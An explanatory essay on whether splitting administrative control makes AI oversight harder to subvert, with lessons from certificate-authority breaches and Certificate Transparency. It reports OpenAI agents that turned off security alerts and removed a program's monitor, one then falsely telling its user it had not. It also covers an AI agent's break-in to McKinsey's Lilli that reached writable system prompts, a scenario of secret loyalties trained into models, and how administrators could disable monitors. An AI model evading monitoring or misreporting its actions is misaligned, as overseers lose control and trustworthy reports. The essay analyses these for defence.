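# Does splitting administrative control make AI oversight harder to subvert?

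## Who holds administrative power over an AI deployment

An AI deployment is a trained model together with the computers, instructions, tools and accounts through which people use it. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Like any business software, a deployment needs to be administered. *Administrative authority* is the power to change how the system runs, who may use it, what is on record about it or whether it runs at all. This includes deciding which version of the weights runs and what other systems it can reach.

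*AI oversight* consists of the people, rules and tools that monitor an AI system and can correct or stop it. It is distinct from administrative authority but depends on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes among its components monitoring dashboards, warning systems, audit logs and staff with the authority to halt the system. An administrator can switch off the dashboard, edit the log and cancel the staff's accounts.

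Administrators' power over a deployment makes them worth attacking. *Capture* means gaining enough administrative authority to turn a system against those it should answer to, whether by intrusion, coercion, bribery or abuse of office. The traditional remedy is to divide the authority among several *key holders*, people or bodies whose approval or cryptographic key counts towards an administrative action. This may make capture harder, or it may only move the danger to the key holders and to the *coordinator*, who chooses them, runs the software they use or decides whose approvals count.

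The question has become more urgent because AI agents now do much of the work inside some companies. An agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through its tools and observes the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's later finding that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Organisations outside AI laboratories are also rapidly deploying agents, both internally and in customer-facing roles, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government.

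OpenAI says its people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. But agents need credentials to do their work, and as they take over more work from employees, fewer employees are in a position to notice or refuse a strange instruction.

### Nine powers

"Control of the model" is too coarse a phrase for this subject, because it covers at least nine powers that different people can hold.

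| Power | What someone who captured it could do to oversight |
|---|---|
| Reading and copying the weights | Run a private copy where no overseer's monitor, log or off switch reaches it |
| Changing the weights | Train in a hidden aim or strip out a safeguard, so that the model in use is no longer the one overseers tested |
| Changing the standing instructions | Direct the model to withhold information from overseers, with no retraining |
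| Granting tools and credentials | Let the model into systems that nobody watches, or into the monitoring system itself |
| Setting the monitors | Raise the threshold for an alarm, or send alerts where nobody reads them |
| Keeping the logs | Delete or rewrite the evidence overseers would need to reconstruct events |
| Stopping | Halt the systems that do the monitoring, or ignore an order to halt a dangerous one |
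| Restarting | Bring a halted system back before overseers have found the fault |
| Recovering lost access | Pose as an administrator who has lost a key, obtain a new one and shut the real overseers out |

Standing instructions, often called the system prompt, are text that the operator places before every conversation. They are the easiest item on the list to change. In 2025, edits to the instructions of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, changed how it answered the public on political subjects.

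When an AI system has tools and credentials, the scope of its access matters more than the model's ability. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) examines what the system may change, who must approve the change, and whether anyone can undo it when the system is confidently wrong. By that reasoning, a weaker model that can only submit changes for review may be safer than a stronger one that has direct access to the scheduler and whose actions are only sparsely logged.

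In practice, the power to stop AI workloads is separate from the power to restart them. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service in which it ran training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. In August it restricted one class of models, Astra, to higher-security environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra fell by 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, and other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. The machines kept running after Astra was restricted, and people other than those who could stop Astra decided what ran on them next.

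Different organisations may also hold these powers. When a business builds an agent on OpenAI's models, OpenAI's own monitor can stop the agent's conversation, and the business can have safety alerts sent to its own system. *Misalignment monitoring*, an OpenAI guide for developers, warns that there is no general way to resume a stopped conversation. Neither party has full control, because the monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the stop arrives, and the stop does not undo it. Reid and colleagues contrast one organisation that governs every agent and has "unilateral reach over the whole" with several organisations under shared rules, each of which has lost that reach.

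*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that security engineers still cite, helps to sort the harms. It distinguishes unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and unauthorised denial of its use. Copying weights is release, rewriting weights, instructions or logs is modification, and a malicious shutdown is denial of use. A division of power that protects well against one of these can leave a deployment more exposed to another.

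### Intruder, insider, agent

An outside intruder starts with no authority and has to find a way in. On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated attack testing, aimed its own AI agent at Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent had no credentials but found 22 entry points that required none. One had a flaw that let an outsider send commands to the database, and within two hours the agent could read and write everything there. That included Lilli's system prompts, its standing instructions, which a single command could have rewritten. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* puts the number of writable system prompts at 95.

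CodeWall did not rewrite Lilli's prompts, and it has a product to sell. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo relays from The Register McKinsey's reply that it fixed the flaws within hours and that outside investigators found no evidence of anyone reaching client data. D'Angelo notes that CodeWall never published the exact commands it used. CodeWall also claims that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail", but this can only describe how a particular platform is set up, since a database can record every write. The account is still a fair warning about where companies keep their AI systems' instructions.

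Insiders abuse authority they already have. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication in a shared system is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. In October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI employee who allegedly planted a listening device in a conference room. The employee had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). The accusation is unproven and concerns eavesdropping rather than administrative credentials, but it suggests that AI companies have to consider foreign governments when they assess insider threats.

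The chief executive is the hardest insider to guard against, because ordinary corporate security is designed to protect the people at the top. *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group might seize a state. In one scenario, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems, then orders those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which passes it on to the one after. No human colleague would need to know. The scenario is not based on a real case, and it assumes AI well beyond what existed at the time. Forethought recommends security that holds against even the most senior insiders, with different human teams in charge of different stages of development and more than one person reviewing all the code.

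The third threat is an AI agent that holds administrative credentials because its job requires them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two such cases at OpenAI. On 3 October, an agent on a repair job turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new location removed the program's monitor to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring off.

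OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet. It thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, and is building tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. For an administrator, the motive matters less than one might expect, because each agent had permissions broad enough to weaken oversight and took a routine instruction as licence to do so, without any bribe or stolen password. The threats also combine, since an intruder who rewrites an agent's standing instructions gains the use of whatever credentials the agent holds.

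### Keys, signatures, certificates and roots of trust

A system that takes orders from administrators needs a way to tell real orders from forged ones, and most systems that have tried to divide authority use public-key cryptography for this. Software generates a linked pair of numbers: a *private key*, which the owner keeps secret, and a *public key*, which anyone can have. The software uses the private key to compute a *digital signature* for a message, a short string of data that fits only that message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one letter of the message has changed. If the scheme is sound, there is no publicly known practical way to produce a valid signature without the private key.

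A valid signature shows that somebody used the private key, but not who used it or whether they acted freely. The signature is still valid if a thief signs with a stolen key or the owner is forced to sign.

Anyone relying on a public key also needs to know whose it is. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular person, machine or website. The bodies that sign certificates for websites are called *certificate authorities*. Checking a certificate requires the authority's own public key, which may come with a certificate from another authority, and so on. The chain has to end at a *root of trust*, a key that a device accepts without further proof because its maker or administrator put it there.

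A server in an AI deployment might load weights only if their fingerprint has been signed with a release key. The fingerprint is a short number computed from the weights file, and it changes if the file does. An attacker who cannot forge the signature can still try to replace the public half of the release key, which the server stores to check signatures, with a public key of their own. The server would then accept any weights the attacker signed.

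### One, some or all

If a company gives five people keys for changing a model's standing instructions, control is distributed, but how secure that control is depends on the *approval rule*, which sets how many keyholders must act to make a change.

If any one of the five key holders may act alone, capture is easier than with a single administrator, because an attacker can try to deceive five people and needs to succeed with only one. However, legitimate work can continue even if four keys are lost. If all five must act, the attacker needs every holder, but one lost key or one holder who refuses causes *lock-out*, where too few holders can act and legitimate administration stops. A *k of n* rule is a compromise that requires a chosen number (k) of the total holders (n) to act. With three of five, the attacker needs three holders, and the company can lose two and still operate.

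The classic argument for dividing authority applies only when several parties must act together, not when any one of them can act alone. Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. Once different people or organisations hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock.

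A rule that makes one action safer can also make another more dangerous. If all five holders must approve *stopping* a model, one bribed holder can keep a dangerous system running. If any one of them can stop it, each can sabotage a useful system, but that is usually the less harmful mistake, provided that somebody can restart it. The effect of storing copies similarly depends on what is copied. Forethought proposes saving the fingerprint of a model's weights in several safe places, and a tamperer would then have to alter every copy to escape notice. But saving the weights themselves in several places makes them easier to steal, because a thief needs only one copy.

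Forethought argues that the risk of a coup is greatest when a single actor has exclusive access to a powerful model's dangerous capabilities. It would not make those capabilities public, however, because each additional recipient could misuse or leak them. It recommends giving access to several trusted recipients and having more than one body monitor what they do.

### The smallest group

Because the word "distributed" is so imprecise, each split is judged from here on by the smallest group that can still do the harmful act and by who can change that group's membership.

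The first half of the test has to count every route to the act, including those that no procedure mentions. If McKinsey had required three signatures in an administration screen before anyone could edit Lilli's instructions, the database flaw that CodeWall describes would have bypassed the screen, and the smallest group able to make the edit would have been one outsider. In OpenAI's October cases, the smallest group was one agent on a routine coding job. The answer also differs between acts, so the test has to be run separately for copying the weights, silencing a monitor and blocking a shutdown. Large systems need a formal method, described later, but small ones can be worked out by hand.

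The second half comes from Saltzer and Schroeder, who ask whether a user named O'Hara could in any way access a certain file. Answering this requires checking not only whether O'Hara has access now, but also whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on.

In the company with five key holders and a rule of three, if one technician in the identity department can enrol new keys, that technician can enrol three and approve anything. The smallest group able to do this is then one person, who isn't on the list of key holders. A help desk that replaces lost keys after a phone call is just as dangerous. The company could instead require three of the five to approve any new key. Saltzer and Schroeder call this kind of arrangement self control, where each authorisation specifies who may change it. Under what they call hierarchical control, a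 higher authorisation governs the change. Self control removes the technician's power, but if three holders lose their keys, the other two can't appoint replacements. Hierarchical control lets whoever is at the top of the hierarchy restore access, but they could use the same power to get around the rule of three.

The person at the top of a company is usually the chief executive, who may be able to dismiss the key holders without holding a key. Replacing three key holders takes longer than stealing three keys, and colleagues will probably notice, so splitting control still gives some protection. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards while seizing power. It emphasizes safeguards that no leader can remove alone, such as government oversight, because the company cannot change who the overseers are.

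## How one breached certificate authority could endanger every website

The web relies on many certificate authorities (CAs) in many countries, and each can vouch for websites without the others' approval. This applies the any-one-of-n rule across the whole web, and attackers have been trying to exploit it for years.

### How a browser checks a certificate

When someone opens a bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate containing the site's name, its public key, an expiry date and a signature. The browser checks that the name matches the address and that the certificate is in date, then checks the signature. Sophos explains that a certificate authority (CA) generally uses its root key to sign an intermediate certificate rather than website certificates. The intermediate certificate belongs to the CA or an authorised business partner, and its key signs the website's certificate.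 This chain leads back to a root certificate, which the browser trusts because it is on a list in the browser or operating system. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, ships such a list with its software.

The browser may also check with the CA whether the certificate has been revoked (cancelled before its expiry date). The site must also prove that it holds the private key matching the certificate, so an impostor can't impersonate the site just by copying its certificate.

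An impostor therefore needs a new certificate that pairs the bank's name with the impostor's own key, and a way to divert the bank's visitors. With both, the impostor can carry out a man-in-the-middle attack, reading everything the visitor and the bank send each other and passing it on. *TLS Proxies* (2014) shows that a substitute certificate from a rogue or compromised certificate authority passes the same validation as the genuine one.

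The standard check does not test whether the CA that signed a certificate is the one the bank chose, so however carefully the bank picks its CA, an attacker can target any other. *TrustBase* (2016) cites a count of over 1,800 CAs that could issue a certificate for any website, and adds that the mechanisms for restricting a CA's scope went unused in practice. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) puts the number at dozens of root CAs and hundreds of intermediates, and describes the result as "weakest-link" security. The counts probably differ in part because one company can run many CAs. DigiNotar, a Dutch firm whose 2011 failure is the best documented, ran at least 30.

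### The chance that at least one falls

Suppose each of n CAs has a chance p of being breached in a given year. Each CA avoids a breach that year with probability 1 − p. If breaches are independent, all n avoid one with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of 100 CAs has an independent 1% chance of being breached, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (0.99)^100, or about 63%. With ten CAs it is just under 10%, and with one it is 1%. The 1% is an illustration, not a measured rate, but whatever the rate, adding a CA never makes the web safer from forgery under this rule. It does make lock-out less likely, since a website whose CA fails can buy a certificate from another.

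The 63% figure depends heavily on the assumption that breaches are independent. If all 100 CAs ran the same software and a flaw in it was the only way in, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be only 1%, but any breach would affect all 100. If instead an attacker tried the CAs one by one and stopped at the first success, two would hardly ever be breached in the same year, and the 1% risks would add up to nearly 100%. The expected number of breached CAs is one a year in all three cases, but the chance of at least one breach ranges from 1% to nearly 100%, so 63% is a reasonable middle figure.

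Some CAs are also less secure than others. If 99 of them each had a 0.1% risk of being breached and the last had a 20% risk, the chance of at least one breach would be about 27%, mostly because of the one weak CA. Websites that had never used that CA would be at risk along with its customers.

### DigiNotar, summer 2011

DigiNotar started in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries. By 2011 it sold website certificates, issued electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and supplied certificates for government services such as vehicle and property registration. Several browsers and operating systems had its root certificate on their lists of trusted authorities. In *Black Tulip*, the security company Fox-IT's final report, Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the breach from some 400 disk images.

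On 17 June 2011 an intruder broke into two of DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated software with known holes. The intruder installed scripts on them for transferring files, and from there reached a database server in the office network the same day. By 29 June the intruder was scanning for a way further in. Late on 1 July they reached the part of the network that held the CA servers, and within two hours they were using an administrator's rights there. The investigators never established how the intruder got there from the office network.

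The intruder then spent nine days learning to use the CA software, crashing at least one program, and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. More followed in bursts on 18 and 20 July. The intruder compromised all eight CA servers. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 rogue certificates, including 26 for Google's domain, 25 for the CIA's website, and others for Skype, Facebook and the anonymity network Tor. The true number may be higher, because the intruder had deleted records and the investigators also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate.

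DigiNotar had a daily test that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, they immediately found rogue certificates. They revoked the ones they could find and called in a security firm, and by the end of July they believed they had contained the breach. But they had missed one certificate from 10 July that was valid for every address ending in google.com. Its serial number survived only in a deleted file.

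From 4 August, somebody used that certificate on a large scale against people in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker most likely fed false answers to the servers that translate website names into network addresses, so that people trying to visit Google reached a fake site. The attacker could then collect passwords and login cookies, read stored mail, and use the mailbox to reset passwords on other services.

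Many of the victims' browsers checked with DigiNotar whether the certificate was still good. DigiNotar's server returned "good" 654,313 times, because that was the prescribed response for any serial number DigiNotar had not revoked, including numbers it had no record of. The victim count, 298,140 network addresses, comes from the logs of those requests. It only roughly indicates how many people were affected, since several people can share an address and one person can use several. The final report's summary places 95% of the addresses in Iran. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), Fox-IT's interim report, had put the share above 99%. Investigators sampled the addresses outside Iran and found mainly relays that people use to disguise their location.

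The attack was discovered through a check that most websites did not have. Google had built a list of the genuine keys for its own sites into its Chrome browser, a practice called pinning. On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google forum that Chrome had blocked the page. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust"* points out that browser makers can pin keys for some popular sites but not for the whole web. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, and a Dutch court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

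### Why DigiNotar's internal divisions failed

On paper, DigiNotar had divided its authority quite well. Its procedure required two people to approve a certificate request. It kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs with keys but is built not to release them. The module was in a room protected by a hand scanner, a PIN and a double set of doors. The company's network had 24 separate segments.

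DigiNotar divided its network into segments, but some of its firewall's 156 rules let traffic pass between them. The intruder disguised remote-control sessions as ordinary encrypted web traffic to reach machines that had no direct internet connection. The eight CA servers also formed a single *trust domain*, meaning everything an attacker gains by taking over one administrator or owner. They belonged to the same Windows domain, so one username and password opened all of them, however the network was segmented. Prins adds that the password was weak enough to guess by brute force.

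The two-person approval took place in the office software. Once two people had approved a request, the software marked it as approved in a database, an employee processed it, and the CA server signed it automatically. The intruder bypassed the approval step by giving instructions directly to the CA server from inside. For certificates that staff made by hand, the operator needed a colleague to open the secure room, but a remote-control session didn't require entering the room. By the smallest-group test, one person with the administrator password was enough to get around DigiNotar's two-person rule.

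The hardware module protected the keys against copying, and there is no evidence that the intruder copied any. But a server with access to an active key can make the module sign anything. Staff activated keys with a smartcard and a PIN, and several CAs' keys then stayed active around the clock because the servers used them to publish regular lists of revoked certificates. If a key for signing approved model weights were kept in such a module, an intruder could not copy it but could still use it through a compromised server whenever the key was active.

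Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that they could rule out only one DigiNotar certificate authority as a source of rogue certificates. This was the CCV authority, which issued certificates for electronic payments in shops. The intruder took over its server like the others and even ran password-cracking tools on it. But the server had no active key to sign with unless its smartcard was present, and administrator access could not substitute for the card. The card had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout the intrusion.

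The CA servers also kept their own logs, but the intruder had full control of those servers. An entry showing misuse might be real, but investigators could not rule out misuse just because an entry was missing. The hardware module erased its log whenever someone switched it off. Its manufacturer recommended sending the records to a separate machine, but DigiNotar had not set this up. Nobody could therefore show which certificates were sound. The intruder might even have issued near-copies of old certificates with earlier dates, which made honest certificates from before the breach suspect as well. All the certificates except CCV's had to be withdrawn, even though Dutch public services ran on some of them. The tax and customs administration depended so heavily on two of DigiNotar's systems that the investigators could not shut them down to examine them.

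### Comodo and its partners

Three months before the DigiNotar intrusion, an attacker got certificates from Comodo, another CA, with far less effort. Comodo let business partners, called registration authorities, check applicants and order certificates on its behalf. According to Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011), the attacker took over one partner's account, created a new user under it and ordered nine certificates for names including Google, Yahoo, Skype and Microsoft's login page. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) says Comodo issued them within two hours, directly from one of its roots.

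Nobody broke into Comodo's own CA systems or touched its signing keys. The systems issued the certificates as they would for any partner's order. An internal check caught the certificates almost immediately, and Comodo revoked all nine. Comodo knows that the attacker received at least one, and its server already reported that one as revoked when the attacker tested it. So Comodo's outer defence was weaker than DigiNotar's, but its detection was much better, which mattered more to the public.

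In the formula, n is therefore larger than the number of CAs, because it has to include every account that can make a CA sign a certificate. Browser users had no practical way of knowing how many such accounts there were.

Any CA that could sign certificates for every website could also give that full power to others, without the agreement of any other CA or the websites concerned. SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* records that in 2011 the Turkish CA TurkTrust mistakenly gave two customers intermediate certificates, which carried this power. Sixteen months later, somebody used one to forge a certificate for Google. In 2015 the Chinese CA CNNIC deliberately gave an intermediate certificate to a company, MCS Holdings, that was not set up to run a CA. MCS also used it to forge Google certificates.

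The two breaches of 2011 also bear on the independence assumption. The investigators found a script on a DigiNotar server with a personal message containing a Persian phrase that had also appeared after the Comodo breach. Anyone could have copied the phrase, but the simplest explanation is that the same person or group attacked both CAs. If so, the 63% estimate is too low, because this attacker was moving from one CA to the next.

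### Governments that can order a signature

Comodo concluded from the Iranian network addresses and the choice of targets that its attacker was probably acting for a state. It also reasoned that the certificates were useful only to someone who could control how names resolve to addresses. Wired, which Hoogstraaten and colleagues cite, reported that an independent Iranian hacker had claimed responsibility. Neither account is proven. A state with CAs on its own territory can more simply order one of them to sign a fraudulent certificate.

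In *Certified Lies*, Soghoian and Stamm (2010) described the compelled certificate creation attack, in which an agency forces a CA to issue a false certificate, then uses it to read a target's encrypted traffic. They had no direct evidence that anyone was doing this, but they found that companies were selling interception equipment designed for it. When the paper came out, the security researcher Matt Blaze described turnkey products, apparently available only to government agencies, that depended on forged certificates from cooperative CAs. The market for these products suggests that buyers had some way to get the certificates, but it is not a documented case of compulsion. Six years later, *TrustBase* referred to some recent evidence that governments were coercing CAs.

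It is easier to show that a government could legally compel a CA to cooperate than that any has done so. *Timing Analysis of SSL/TLS Man in the Middle Attacks* (2013) notes that CAs answer to the government of the country they operate in. Some governments run their own CAs and have no need to compel one. In 2014 India's National Informatics Centre, a government body, issued unauthorised certificates for Google and Yahoo domains. It blamed a compromise and reported four certificates, but SSLMate says that Google knew of others. Outsiders cannot tell whether a state CA was broken into or followed an order. Microsoft's list of trusted roots included the CA, but several others did not, which limited the damage. According to the PKI Consortium (2014), programs that relied on Windows were exposed, while Firefox, which keeps its own list, and Apple's systems were not.

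*Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) treats reliance on foreign CAs as a risk to a country's digital autonomy, and relays advice that websites should consider which country their CA is in. The advice is sound for revocation, because a domestic CA is less exposed than a foreign one to sanctions or political pressure to cancel a site's certificate. It does much less against forgery, because a Dutch website that buys from a Dutch CA can still be impersonated with a false certificate from any foreign CA the browser trusts, unless the browser can detect the change.

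An attacker who controls network routes may not need a CA's cooperation. Before issuing a certificate, a CA typically checks that the applicant controls the website, for example by asking the applicant to put a particular file there and then fetching it. *Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* (2020) describes how an attacker can redirect the CA's traffic during that check, so that the CA fetches the file from the attacker's machine. Even an honest and well-defended CA then issues the attacker a certificate for the website.

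### Was it only poor security?

Standard security practices could have addressed many of the failures at DigiNotar. Prins lists unpatched web servers, a weak password, no antivirus software on the machines examined and no secure central logging. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend isolating vital systems from the internet, keeping logs on a separate machine, and having someone other than the system administrator manage the firewall. SSLMate attributes DigiNotar's breach to insufficient segmentation and generally poor practice, and Comodo's to letting resellers check who controlled a domain. On this reading, the breaches resulted from poor practice at two companies, not from a flaw in the web's design.

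There is good evidence that better security practice at CAs helps. Comodo tightened its controls after 15 March, and when an attacker got into a reseller's account on 26 March, the attempt to order a certificate failed. The smartcard that DigiNotar kept in a vault worked as a safeguard. DigiNotar's daily test would probably have caught the first certificates more than a week earlier if it had been running. If each of 100 CAs cut its yearly risk of a breach from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one breach in a year would fall from 63% to about 10%.

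But reducing that chance to 1%, the level of a single average CA in the example, would require each of the 100 to have a yearly risk of about 0.01%, or one breach in 10,000 years. Even the CAs with the least money and the least to lose would have to achieve this. Past behaviour gives little reason to expect it. In 2008, three years before the Comodo breach, a researcher obtained a certificate for a Mozilla address from another Comodo reseller, showing that the reseller did no checks. Other CAs kept trusting resellers after Comodo stopped. Serrano, Hadan and Camp analysed more than 1,300 instances of CA behaviour and found several CAs whose business models favoured issuing certificates over following the rules. This suggests that poor practice results from incentives rather than bad luck.

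The problem has persisted despite experience. *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise (Mozilla Bug 2033170)* (NewMaxx, 2026) recounts how an attacker broke into the CA DigiCert in April 2026 by sending a malicious file through its customer-support chat. The attacker obtained 27 certificates for signing software, not websites, and used them to make malware look legitimate. An outside researcher noticed before DigiCert did. In October 2026, eMudhra had to revoke eight intermediate certificates with recoverable keys, even though it had used certified hardware and passed two audit cycles. Any of those keys would have let its holder impersonate any website, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (eMudhra, 2026).

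Better security also doesn't protect against a lawful order. Even a CA with perfect defences has to decide whether to obey an order from its government, and its p in the formula then depends on what that government wants.

The reading correctly explains why DigiNotar fell, but not why the damage spread so far. The Gmail users in Iran were not DigiNotar's customers, and neither they nor Google had chosen it. They were exposed because any CA may sign for any site. Limiting each CA's reach would have protected them even if DigiNotar's servers had been just as badly run. Unmitigated Risk, a blog on the certificate system, argued in 2025 for restricting the scope of CAs that issue few certificates. If each CA could sign only for its own customers, the chance that some CA falls in a year would still be 63% in the example, but any given website would face only its own CA's 1% risk. The technical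 means of restricting scope already existed in 2011, but someone would have had to decide which sites each CA may sign for, and would then have held power over every CA. Browser makers already came closest to that position because they choose the root lists. In the years after DigiNotar, they relied mainly on two other remedies, removing CAs that misbehaved and making CAs publish what they sign in the public logs known as Certificate Transparency.

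## Public logs that expose what an authority has signed

DigiNotar kept its records on servers that the intruder came to control. Certificate Transparency moves the record outside the certificate authority's control. Browsers that enforce it accept a certificate only with evidence that someone submitted the certificate to logs that anyone can read.

Google proposed the system in 2012 and was enforcing it in Chrome by 2018, according to Zeltser's *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2013) set out the rules in an experimental internet specification, RFC 6962. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) followed as a successor, but working logs have mostly kept the first version's design.

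A *transparency log* is a public record that its operator can add to but cannot secretly alter. This property comes from a way of arranging fingerprints called a Merkle tree.

### A tree of four certificates

A log may hold billions of certificates, too many for most people to download and compare. The log's software therefore condenses the list into one short fingerprint, the *head*, which the operator signs and publishes. The software fingerprints each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results the same way until one is left.

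Real logs use a function called SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. This example uses a simpler, insecure function that multiplies the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, adds the results, and keeps the last two digits. Suppose certificates A, B, C and D have the fingerprints 12, 45, 30 and 81.

| Fingerprint | Calculation | Result |
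|---|---|---|
| AB | 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351 | 51 |
| CD | 3 × 30 + 7 × 81 = 657 | 57 |
| Head | 3 × 51 + 7 × 57 = 552 | 52 |

An *inclusion proof* shows that a certificate is in the log. Someone who holds certificate C can compute its fingerprint, 30. The log supplies two more fingerprints, 81 for D and 51 for AB. Combining 30 with 81 gives 57, and combining 51 with 57 gives 52, which matches the published head. Doubling the size of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so the proof for a log of a billion certificates needs about 30 fingerprints, or roughly a kilobyte.

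A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2012), an earlier draft of the specification, splits an uneven list at the largest power of two smaller than its length. Before D arrived, the log had three entries, which split into AB and C, so the old head was 3 × 51 + 7 × 30 = 363, or 63.

Someone who wrote down 63 can now check whether the head 52 extends the same list. The log supplies 51 for AB, 30 for C and 81 for D. The first two numbers reproduce the old head, 63, and all three reproduce the new one, 52. Because the same pieces produce both heads, the first three entries are unchanged. If the operator had swapped B for a certificate with the fingerprint 46, AB would have become 58, and combining it with C would no longer produce 63. With SHA-256, the operator has no practical way to find substitute pieces that produce both heads.

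### Promises from separate operators

Adding a certificate to a log takes time, and website operators don't want to wait. So before a CA issues a certificate, it sends each log a near-identical draft that browsers would reject. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. The CA copies these timestamps into the final certificate and signs it.

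A browser checks the signatures on the promises against a list of log keys that the browser's maker supplies. It doesn't contact the log, so the check doesn't delay the page. As Laurie explains, anyone who has seen a promise can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log cannot produce one, the signed promise is evidence of the log's misconduct.

Chrome's policy requires promises from at least two different log operators, so that the browser doesn't depend on just one. A certificate valid for up to 180 days needs two promises, and one valid for longer needs three.

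Under this rule, a single CA, or one person with access to its signing system, can still forge a certificate. But to use the forgery against Chrome without publishing it, the attacker also needs two log operators to promise falsely that they will log it. A secret forgery therefore takes at least three organisations, or two if the CA also runs a log, as DigiCert and Let's Encrypt do. If browsers had enforced logging in 2011, they would have rejected the forged google.com certificate unless DigiNotar's intruder had published it.

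A public log is useful only if somebody reads it. In September 2025 it emerged that the Croatian certificate authority Fina had issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, a Cloudflare service that looks up website addresses. Zeltser recounts that Cloudflare's alerts missed the certificates and an outside researcher found them. Microsoft's root list included Fina, so the Edge browser and other Windows programs that use the list were exposed. Cloudflare missed the certificates even though it is a security company that runs logs itself, so it is hard to assume that a hospital or a local newspaper watches for certificates issued in its own name.

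Whoever spots a false certificate in the log must also be able to act on it. A website's owner can ask the CA to revoke the certificate, but a CA that issued it under a government's orders may refuse. The owner then depends on browser makers to block it. Logging also can't undo any harm done with the certificate before it was discovered.

### When one log shows two histories

A dishonest log operator can keep its promise and still hide a forgery by showing different people different trees, which is called a *split-view* attack. Suppose a CA forges a certificate X, with the fingerprint 90, and the log's operator is helping. The operator shows the public a tree of A, B, C and D, with the head 52, and shows one victim a tree of A, B, C and X, with the head 93. Both trees are valid, and the victim can even obtain a correct inclusion proof for X.

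Two people who compare heads will immediately notice the deception, and Laurie relies on this comparison to catch the operator. The operator also has to keep up the deception indefinitely, because no consistency proof can link 93 to any later version of the public tree. But an attacker who controls the victim's internet connection can block the comparison, and people whose governments run the network are the most likely victims.

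One answer is to have outsiders compare heads before the victim sees them. A *witness* is an outside body that remembers the last head it signed. When the log presents a new head, the witness asks for a consistency proof and adds its own signature only if the proof is valid. The witness doesn't need to examine any certificates, so its work takes few computing resources. The victim's software rejects any head that too few witnesses have signed, and can do this without contacting anyone.

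The protection witnesses provide depends on how many of them must sign. Suppose the software requires signatures from seven of ten witnesses. Any two groups of seven share at least four members (7 + 7 − 10). An honest witness will sign only one of two conflicting histories, so the log's operator needs at least four dishonest witnesses to maintain both. In general, if k of n witnesses must sign, the operator needs at least 2k − n dishonest ones. If the software required only five of ten, the operator could show one history to five honest witnesses and another to the other five, without any accomplices. A stricter rule increases the risk of lock-out, since with seven of ten the log stalls when four witnesses are unreachable. Attackers also have reason to target the coordinator who chooses the witnesses.

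In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust"*, Syta and colleagues tested whether witnessing could work at scale. They arranged the witnesses in a communication tree, where each witness combined its own signature with those from the witnesses below it, so that the client received one compact signature. In their prototype, more than 8,000 witnesses co-signed a statement in under two seconds. These witnesses were programs sharing a much smaller number of test machines, so the experiment showed that co-signing can be fast at this scale, but not whether anyone could recruit thousands of witnesses that don't share an owner, a government or a software supplier.

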